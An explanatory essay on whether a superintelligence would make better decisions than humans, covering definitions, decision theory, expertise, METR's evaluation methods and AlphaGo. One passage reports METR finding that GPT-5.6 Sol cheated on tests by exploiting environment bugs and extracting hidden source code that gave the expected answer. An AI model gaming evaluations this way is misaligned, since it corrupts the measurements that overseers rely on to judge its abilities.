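# Would a superintelligence make better decisions than humans in every domain?

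## The claim, and three ways a machine could have the advantage

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly to ask what would happen if people built machines more capable than themselves. Such a system would apparently make better decisions than people in hospitals, courts and laboratories alike, though how obvious this is depends on what "superintelligence" means and where the machine's advantage would come from.

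### The definitions

The mathematician Irving John Good made the first version of the claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition the neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*.

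The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people "in practically every field", among which he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He left open what it was made of and whether it was conscious. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to that year's Edge Question, Bostrom (2009) described a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from this last definition.

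These differences matter for decisions. Good's "all" allows no exceptions, while "practically every", "significant" and "of interest" each allow some, without a list of the exempt domains. The 2014 sentence also omits the earlier explicit mention of wisdom, so it may not cover everything on the earlier list. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom treats wisdom separately, as "the ability to get the important things approximately right", and notes that a society with more collective intelligence need not be wiser.

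The claim also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Good and the early Bostrom both chose the single cleverest person. Bostrom held that companies and the scientific community were not superintelligences because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain does, such as holding a conversation in real time. This definition is reasonable, but it sets the bar at an individual, and institutions make many of the decisions people care about most. Even if a machine could outthink any living cardiologist, we would still need evidence that it makes better decisions than a hospital with laboratories, guidelines and second opinions.

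### True by definition

Bostrom wrote in 2009 that superintelligence would be the last invention humans need to make, because "by definition, it would be much better at inventing than we are". The reasoning is valid, and it applies to any human activity, including making decisions. If a superintelligence is defined as something that outperforms humans at everything, then it makes better decisions than humans. No experiment could show otherwise, since a machine that made worse decisions about bail or chemotherapy would not meet the definition, but the definition doesn't help anyone find a machine that does.

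One substantive claim is that such a system can exist. Koch sees no discernible principle that would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any person alive, though "more intelligent" is a weaker condition than "better in every field". Another claim concerns the size of the advantage. "Greatly" does not specify an amount, and in some fields no advantage is possible. Two careful adults will always draw at noughts and crosses, and no superintelligence could beat either of them. A field's headroom is the gap between the best present human performance and the best that the available information allows, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same in surgery as in chess.

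The remaining open question is whether a system that is superhuman in some fields would be superhuman in the rest. On Bostrom's wording, a machine that outdoes the experts at proofs and programming counts as superintelligent only after somebody has checked how it does on things like settling a custody dispute. So we can't call it superintelligent because of its proofs and programs, then infer from the definition that it must also be better at settling custody disputes.

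### What "intelligence" refers to

One critic of Bostrom's 2014 book argues that he switches between different conceptions of intelligence and that his conclusions depend on his doing so. In some passages, intelligence is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do. In others, it is a single measurable quantity, rather like IQ, and in others still, it is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

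In discussing the intelligence explosion, the book argues that the machine will be good at designing AI because designing AI is one of the things humans can do. This treats intelligence as breadth, but growth that feeds on itself needs a single quantity whose rate of increase depends on its present level. The simplest case is dI/dt = kI, which gives exponential growth, and a bundle of separate abilities supplies no single I to put into the equation. The book also suggests that a very intelligent machine might keep an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. That is plausible for a pure planner, but the critic finds it much less plausible for something that can do everything people do, since people also reflect on their goals and revise them.

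Whether a superintelligence would make better decisions depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. If it means breadth, or outperforming humans in every domain, then it makes better decisions everywhere, but only by definition. If it means planning skill, then it chooses better means to aims that come from elsewhere. If it means having more of a single quantity, nothing follows about any particular domain until someone shows that the quantity drives performance there.

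The best reply is that one definition can include both breadth and planning. Sotala points to the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, the agent receives an observation and a reward after each action. Its intelligence is the reward it can collect over the whole space of environments, drawn from a fixed distribution. This definition is unequivocal. Bostrom's defenders can add that self-improvement does not need a single quantity, because a machine could improve along several variables at once. They can also point to very learned and socially gifted people who had appalling aims. The critic answers that Bostrom still has to show that a few factors improve every ability, when both human psychology and the history of AI look more like a collection of abilities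 tuned to particular tasks.

The reply successfully defends the concept, but it does not show that a superintelligence would make better decisions in every domain. A system can have a very high total score across many environments and still score poorly in one of them. Whether that would happen in practice depends on whether ability is one thing or many, which is an empirical question.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

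Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, summarises them and includes a long discussion by readers.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Bostrom's example, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times biological speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is about right, since five hours at that speed would give it 50,000 hours of thought, or nearly six years without sleep. The outside world would seem almost motionless to it. A teacup takes just under half a second to fall one metre, which the emulation would experience as an hour and a quarter.

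That slowness of the world is also the main limit on what speed can do. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's next guide, reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. Readers of the earlier guide gave examples. A drug may need years to show its effects in patients, some cosmic events come once a decade, and a farmer who thinks ten times faster still gets one summer a year.

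A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. It is strongest on tasks that split into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching the internet for a fact, which does not split well. A person sped up tenfold finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also spend effort on communication between their members. They bring varied knowledge, although a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. The comparison group also changes here, because humanity as a whole already outperforms any one human. Bostrom therefore requires a collective superintelligence to beat existing collectives, which is much harder than beating the cleverest individual.

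A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the gap to two others. Some animals never acquire human abilities even with intensive training, and some people who otherwise function well cannot recognise a simple tune. Extra time would not obviously help either group. Similarly, a quality superintelligence would do things that humans cannot do in practice.

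Bostrom thinks the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do as it stands, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. Building another form would take time, so only direct reach matters for a decision due within days.

### Speed, memory and judgement

For comparing decisions, a simpler division into speed, memory and judgement is more useful. A speed advantage means doing the same thinking in less time, or more thinking in the same time, including by running many copies. This covers most of Bostrom's collective form. A memory advantage means holding, recalling and combining more information than a person can. Judgement means weighing evidence, options and aims well when no rule or calculation settles the choice. Bostrom's quality form combines memory and judgement, but they should be considered separately because the reasons to expect a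 machine to be ahead in each are so different.

The grounds for an advantage in speed and memory are largely physical. *Superintelligence 5* gives the book's figures: components are ten million times faster than neurons, and communication between them is about two million times faster. Bostrom adds that each new copy of a machine, unlike a medical student, can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated.

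A larger memory, however, would not by itself let a machine combine more ideas at once. According to the book, human working memory holds four or five chunks of information, whereas an ordinary computer can hold a library. People can already store information on paper, but they can't relate many items to one another at once, and the computation needed to do so rises steeply with the number of items. One reader in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion suggests that the work grows roughly as n² if the mind matches every item against every other, and as n! if it tries every ordering. Going from five items to nine would then take about 3.2 times the computation in the first case and about 3,000 times in the second.

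There are no such figures for judgement. Bostrom wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more than processing power and memory, but are harder to predict. A machine might not need superhuman judgement, though. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* interprets Bostrom as saying that a system that thinks only as well as a human would already be superhuman because of its other resources. This is the most modest argument for the claim. It implies large gains where people decide badly from haste or ignorance, and small ones where well-informed people with plenty of time still decide badly.

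### Can speed stand in for quality?

There is an argument that an advantage in quality is only an advantage in speed. A Turing machine is a simple abstract device that, given the right program, can carry out any computation. A person with pencil and paper can follow its rules by hand. So, as Bostrom observes in a note in his book, a human can in principle solve every computable problem, though very slowly. If that is right, a person who worked fast enough could do anything a quality superintelligence can do.

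But somebody has to choose the program. A reader in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion imagines giving an extremely fast universal computer to a monkey. The monkey has a fair idea of what it wants but no idea how to get the computer to provide it. A person with the same machine would do better, but would still be limited by their own ability to devise methods. Most of the difficulty in a hard decision lies in the earlier stage of working out what the problem is and what would count as solving it, which the clerk skips because someone else has written the instructions.

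Accuracy is a smaller problem. One participant had emulated a Turing machine in a class and concluded that even a massive team would find the job hard. Another replied that a clerk who fails 5% of the time could repeat the work enough times to catch the errors, which seems right in principle.

Speed and quality also improve a system in different ways. Making a computer 10% faster speeds up every task by 10%, while a better method can make some infeasible tasks easy. For example, processing a million items takes a trillion steps with a method whose work grows as n², but only about twenty million with one whose work grows as n log n. Someone using the worse method would have to work some 50,000 times faster to catch up, and at a billion items, more than 30 million times faster.

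Still, speed does improve quality somewhat. Repeating an experiment reduces its error, and a fast system can generate thousands of candidate answers and keep the best. Generating many candidates helps only where the system has a quick and reliable way to tell which is best, such as a proof checker.

### What experts have that novices lack

Drawing on research by the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson, Sotala divides human expertise into two parts. The first is a store of mental representations, patterns that let experts see at once what kind of situation they face, which cues matter, what to expect next and what people usually do about it. The second is the ability to run mental simulations. When no stored pattern fits, experts can use these to work out how a situation arose or what an action would lead to. Novices are more likely to deliberate carefully over every option, and they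 often do poorly anyway because they do not know which facts are relevant.

Klein's best-known case involves a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a fire that size, and it was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He first attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception. Sotala interprets it as pattern-matching, in which the lieutenant unconsciously compared the fire with past kitchen fires.

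Such patterns come from practice with feedback, and some professions supply very little. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants perform well, while court judges, clinical psychologists, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn whether their predictions were right, whereas an intelligence analyst may get a new kind of problem each time and never find out. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, agreed that the domain must also have stable relationships between the cues an expert can observe and what happens afterwards.

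Sotala expects machines to have room to improve on humans in both parts of expertise, pattern recognition and simulation. A machine could build its patterns from more data and pick up features that people miss. But he points out that data beyond what the correct decision requires brings no advantage, so the gain may be slight where experts already attend to the right cues. Simulation looks more promising. In his example, a forecaster asked whether tests would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains had to work out how long traces survive in a body, who might have poisoned Arafat, and whether someone could have contaminated the remains later. A person who researches one of these questions may lose sight of the others. A machine could give each to a separate process and combine the results. That would be a gain in speed and memory, but deciding how much weight each branch deserves would still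 take judgement. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but he sees no reason to think that humans are close to them.

Human performance is weak in the professions on the bad side of Shanteau's list, so a machine could have a lot of room to improve on it. But performance there is weak partly because feedback is missing, and a machine that learns from feedback will lack it too. Memory helps to some extent, since a system could pool the outcomes of cases from thousands of courts, while one judge sees only the outcomes of her own cases. Memory cannot help when nobody observes the outcome, or when people disagree about which outcome would have been good. Sotala measures capability by how well an agent predicts which actions further its goals, and that measure applies only once somebody has settled the goals.

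## What makes one decision better than another

A decision combines beliefs, options and aims. A surgeon deciding whether to operate has beliefs about what is wrong with the patient and what the operation would do, the options she has thought of, and aims such as a longer life or less pain for the patient. She might misjudge the odds, overlook a drug that would work just as well, or give five extra years to a patient who would have preferred two comfortable ones. A machine could be better than her on one of these and worse on another, so anyone who claims that it decides better needs a way to combine all three into one measure.

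### Expected utility

Decision theorists usually compare options by their expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is by the decision-maker's aims. To find the expected utility of an option, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The best option has the highest total.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980) applied this method to medical treatment in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, working out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out the basic formula in *The threshold model revisited*. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains pB and loses (1 − p)H on average, so it is the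 better choice when p is above H/(B + H).

Suppose there are 100 patients. Fifty have a 10% chance of a disease and fifty have a 50% chance, so on average 30 are ill. Treating a sick patient gains 8 points, treating a healthy one loses 2, and doing nothing scores 0. Treatment is therefore worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 2/(8 + 2), or 20%. A doctor who cannot tell the two groups apart estimates a 30% chance for everyone and treats them all. He gains 240 points from the 30 sick patients and loses 140 on the 70 healthy ones, for a score of 100. A second doctor can tell the groups apart and treats only the high-risk one. She gains 200 points from 25 sick patients and loses 50 on 25 healthy ones, for a score of 150.

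A doctor with perfect foresight would score 240 by treating only the 30 sick patients. But neither doctor can observe anything that distinguishes the sick from the healthy within a group. The first doctor could therefore improve by at most 50 points, not 140, and a superintelligence with the second doctor's information and options would also score 150.

Having better options can matter as much as having better beliefs. Suppose a perfect test is available, but using it lowers the score by half a point per patient. The test is worth using on anyone whose chance of disease is between 6.25% and 75%. Below that range, testing loses more points than it gains on average, and above it the doctor may as well treat without testing. Pauker and Kassirer derived general formulas for these two limits. Both groups' chances of disease fall between the limits, so both doctors would test everybody, treat the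 30 who are ill and score 190. The second doctor's skill at forecasting then gives her no advantage, and a doctor who thinks of the test outscores a better forecaster who doesn't.

### Whose weights?

The weights of 8 and 2 are part of the value standard, which is the set of aims and relative weights someone uses to score a decision. If the patients dread the side effects and weigh them at 12 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 12/(8 + 12), or 60%. Neither group reaches it, so the best policy without the test is to treat nobody. The table gives the average score for each policy under both sets of weights.

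| Policy | Side effects weighed at 2 | Side effects weighed at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100 | −600 |
| Treat only the high-risk group | 150 | −100 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat exactly those who are ill | 240 | 240 |

If the second doctor keeps the old weight on side effects, she still treats the high-risk group and scores minus 100. A colleague who can't tell the groups apart but has asked the patients about side effects would treat nobody and score zero. Her forecasts still help, because the first doctor would score minus 600 with the same wrong weight. If she could predict perfectly, the weight on side effects would make no difference, because she would never treat a healthy patient. But that depends on everyone agreeing that sick patients should have the treatment. Parents fighting over custody may want different things even when they agree on every fact, and better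 forecasts won't resolve that disagreement.

Djulbegovic and colleagues set the treatment threshold according to how bad the patient considers each outcome. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of blood clots but causes serious bleeding in 2 out of 100 patients. Someone who considers a bleed exactly as bad as a clot should take it if their risk of a clot without it exceeds 2.5%, which is 2% divided by 0.8. Someone who considers a bleed three times as bad should take it only if that risk exceeds 7.5%. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express this trade-off as the largest number of patients one would be willing to treat to prevent a single event, which is 50 for the first person and about 17 for the second. If both face a 5% risk, the first should take the drug and the second should not, even if they agree on every medical fact.

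Doctors rarely use the threshold model, and Djulbegovic and colleagues note that its thresholds have seemed implausible compared with the ones doctors act on. One explanation is that people often violate expected utility theory, perhaps because they want to avoid regret. Another is that the original model left out values that doctors and patients reasonably hold. So a machine that follows the formula more closely than a doctor does may not make better decisions. Someone first has to check that the formula includes what the patients care about.

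### Good bets that lose

The scores above are averages, and a good decision can turn out badly in any one case. Decision quality is how good a choice was given the evidence available at the time, regardless of how it turned out. As the psychologist Ward Edwards wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet". With the original weights, the second doctor is right to leave the 50 low-risk patients untreated, even though on average five of them will be ill.

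People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the pairs of cases that differed only in the result, they rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of pairs and higher after a failure in 9%. Across the paper's experiments, participants who were asked thought they shouldn't take outcomes into account, but they did so anyway. Twenty students is a small sample, but a replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations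 of Decision Quality* (2023), also found the bias.

Outcomes are still sometimes useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that when an evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. People judging an AI system whose reasoning is hard to inspect are often in this position.

Luck also tends to even out over many similar decisions. Under the original weights, treating low-risk patients is a mistake. A doctor who treats ten of them will still do better than a colleague who treats none about 7% of the time, and equally well about 19% of the time. With 50 such patients, he will do better less than 1% of the time. A handful of very good or very bad results is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a machine's decisions, and results from a few hundred similar cases are much stronger evidence.

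Even a test with a few hundred cases can miss a rare disaster. Imagine a machine that scores 1.1 points per patient in ordinary cases, compared with the first doctor's 1.0, but loses 2,000 points through an error once in every 10,000 cases. Those errors lower its average by 0.2 points per patient, to about 0.9, so the machine is worse than the doctor. But about nine in ten trials with 1,000 patients would include no such error, and the machine would probably look better. To test it fairly, evaluators have to look for such errors deliberately, for instance by trying unusual cases, as well as report the average.

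### A fair comparison

The result also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. A machine that told the two groups of patients apart would beat the first doctor by 50 points but only tie with the second, so whether it was "better than doctors" would depend on which doctor the testers chose.

A comparison of judgement should also give both sides the same information and time. If a machine reads the whole medical record while the doctor gets a one-page summary, the machine may win only because it had more information. A hospital choosing which to use should instead test each side as it would normally work, since reading everything is something machines are good at. But a win under those conditions may come entirely from speed or memory.

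Whether a human or an AI system does better can depend on the budget. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on budgets smaller than this, and the human achieves more on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that human contributors spent $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed. It then had six AI models work on the problem and estimated their expenditure horizons at between $0 and $3,300. The best model would therefore outperform humans on a budget of $1,000 but not on one of $10,000. Newer models may do better.

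Comparing decisions also requires an independent way to tell whether a decision was right, such as a proof checker or a confirmed diagnosis. In the treatment example, somebody eventually has to find out who was ill. Much ordinary work has no such check. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may disagree about whether someone did a task well even after it is finished, and in some fields, including the courts, nobody ever observes what the other choice would have led to.

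METR ran into this problem when it added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. These results are reasonable evidence that the models' judgement lags behind their coding. But the first task could not easily have shown that a model's judgement was better than the staff's, because a model that disagrees with the staff is marked down even when it is right.

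### Efficiency relative to humans

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a much stricter standard than a higher average score. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, which he helped create, defines an agent as efficient relative to you if you can never systematically predict its errors. You cannot tell whether its estimates will be too high or too low, and you cannot think of a strategy that would serve its aims better than the one it picks. A system efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost certainly be a superintelligence.

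An efficient agent can still be wrong. It might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody could predict that its estimate would be 10% too high. Arbital compares this to share prices in busy markets, which often turn out to be wrong, although hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will rise or fall over the next month. By contrast, the first doctor in the treatment example is not efficient relative to the second. His estimates are calibrated, since 30% of the patients he gives a 30% chance of being ill are ill. But the second doctor knows that 30% is too high for one group of these patients and too low for the other.

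A system can beat every human and still fall short of this standard. When the Arbital entry was written, chess programs were far stronger than any person, yet a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move than the program's. An ordinary player could not, so the program was efficient only relative to ordinary players. Companies fall short more clearly. When a company fires its chief executive, its share price often rises because many traders had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. A human who can predict a machine's errors will improve on its decisions by correcting them, even if the human would do far worse alone.

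A superintelligence might be expected to be efficient because it could use any reasoning that would let a person spot its error, and correct the error itself. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says more cautiously that the machine may also see the flaws you see, and that its best move may be better than the best one you found. The argument is persuasive when both sides have the same information. But a nurse who saw the patient wince knows something that a machine cannot work out from the chart, however well it reasons. The argument also requires the machine to be able to think of every useful hypothesis and strategy that people can. One Arbital reader tries to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything, but he assumes that it is by definition better than humans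 at predicting its own errors, which is most of what he set out to prove.

Another commenter doubts that the concept is needed. He argues that an AI system doesn't suddenly become more dangerous or valuable when it becomes smarter than people in every way, so that threshold matters little. Someone replying to him defends the concept as a reminder not to expect a very capable system to miss something obvious, but concedes that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do. The objection is a good one for questions about safety or economic value, but efficiency at least makes a claim about every domain testable. One person who could reliably predict the system's errors from the same information would refute the claim, and failed attempts to do so would make it more credible without proving it.

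Efficiency also does not settle whose values a decision should be judged by, because it measures an agent's choices by the agent's own preferences. The second doctor, for example, gives side effects a weight of 2 when treating the high-risk group. Nobody with her information and options could suggest a choice that served her aims better, yet she scores minus 100 by the patients' own weights. Even a fully efficient machine would therefore make good decisions for people only if it had the right aims, and who should set those aims is a separate question.

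### One model, three scores

METR's best-known measurement shows how much a verdict can depend on the scoring rule. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take on tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a set of software tasks and runs the system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the system's success rate as the tasks get longer and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

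METR's time horizons depend on several measurement choices as well as on the AI's answers. METR calculates how long a task takes from the people who succeeded at it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also counts failed human attempts, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes how fast they double. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human sample is very small and unrepresentative, and that few of the tasks penalize mistakes, so a tendency to cause rare disasters would barely affect the score. He also notes that horizons are much shorter if the system has to succeed 80% of the time.

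The choice of tasks matters too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that time horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long on benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. His benchmark figures are estimates from a separate index of AI capabilities, so the ratios are rough.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

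METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which put the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the attempts as successes in the same test runs gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest estimate.

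The rule also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

METR's usual rule is right for a customer who wants working software, since a program that passes the tests only by cheating is worthless to them. Someone assessing the danger to computer networks might want to give credit for the cheating, because finding and exploiting a bug takes skill. Discarding the attempts could overstate the model's ability, because it may have cheated mostly on tasks that it could not do honestly. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that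 the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

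## Go: superhuman play under fixed rules

The board game Go leaves little room for the disputes people often have about what the right decision would have been. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, so a loser can't blame hidden information or bad luck. Decisions are judged by whether they lead to a win, and the final score determines who won.

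There is no answer key for checking a single move. In principle every move is either right or wrong, because perfect play from any position leads to a definite result, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for any computer to work through. Players calculate as far ahead as they can and then estimate who is winning, which is the closest thing in Go to judgement.

### How AlphaGo Zero chose a move

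In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

AlphaGo Zero is built around a neural network that takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A move's probability reflects how promising it looks. A player that used only the network would pick the move with the highest probability.

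A tree search then tests these first impressions by working through possible continuations. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions already examined beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The program repeats this choice at each step, for both players, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages for every move that led there.

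Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 10%. Once the search has tried the first move 19 times and the second never, their bonuses are proportional to 0.4/20 and 0.1/1, so the second move's is five times as large. The search will soon try it unless the first move has been giving much better results. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations before each move it played, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then favoured the moves it had tried most often.

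The search also improved the network. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and training adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the games' results. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

### Calculation and trained judgement

Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Its network alone, without looking ahead, scored 3,055. Taken literally, the difference means the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

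Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which searched with 176 graphics processors in these tests. At those ratings, the network would win nearly four in ten games against that version.

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating can't be divided into 3,055 points for judgement and 2,130 for calculation, because the scale's zero is arbitrary and the search relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions it reaches. The network's judgement is also partly the product of past calculation, because training adjusted its output towards the results of earlier searches. The longer of the two training runs included 29 million practice games, which would take a person playing ten games a day nearly 8,000 years. AlphaGo Zero's speed advantage therefore helped it both to form its judgement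 in training and to check that judgement during play.

### Playing without human knowledge

AlphaGo Zero did not need a store of human knowledge to play well. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It learned only late in training to handle ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

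Human play evidently had a lot of room for improvement, even after thousands of years of practice. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous 37th move against Lee Sedol. In 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version called AlphaGo Master. Afterwards he said that no human had touched "the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, so the program that beat Ke Jie also had room for improvement. Nobody knows how much better today's programs could get, because perfect play is still unknown.

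### What human players learned from the programs

Human players have since used some of that room to improve. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They compared each move with the one chosen in the same position by KataGo, a superhuman program that anyone can download. Each human move scored 100 minus the number of percentage points by which its estimated chance of winning fell below that of KataGo's move, so a move three points worse scored 97.

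The quality of professional moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victories and the release of the first public superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017. An ordinary move improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, the gain would add up to roughly 18 points. The move that first set each game apart from all earlier games improved more, by about 1.1 points. Before the programs appeared, these new moves were on average 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards the gap shrank to 0.1 points.

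KataGo supplied the scores, so players could have raised theirs by memorising the moves it rated highest. Shin and colleagues tested this by removing the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that stage almost every game has reached a position that neither player has seen before. There is also some evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* reports another study by Shin and colleagues, in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

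People have found calculation harder to learn. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence is stronger now than it used to be, a trend that began around 2008 and peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory. In evenly balanced games, however, human error rates still rise as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. One would expect this if people can adopt a machine's ideas about which positions are good but still have to keep track of every fight in their own working memory.

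A match in July 2026 gave a rough idea of the remaining gap between humans and AI. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but he began each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. In Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he said he had chosen the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during his turns (Yangcheng Evening News, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

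In the second game, Shin Jin-seo followed a sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes the sequence as one of the patterns that entered Go through AI, so he was beating KataGo partly with knowledge people had gained from AI. He also observed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This is probably because it learned by playing against itself, and such risks rarely work against an opponent that strong, though they might be the better choice against a tired human. Three games are weak evidence, however, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones.

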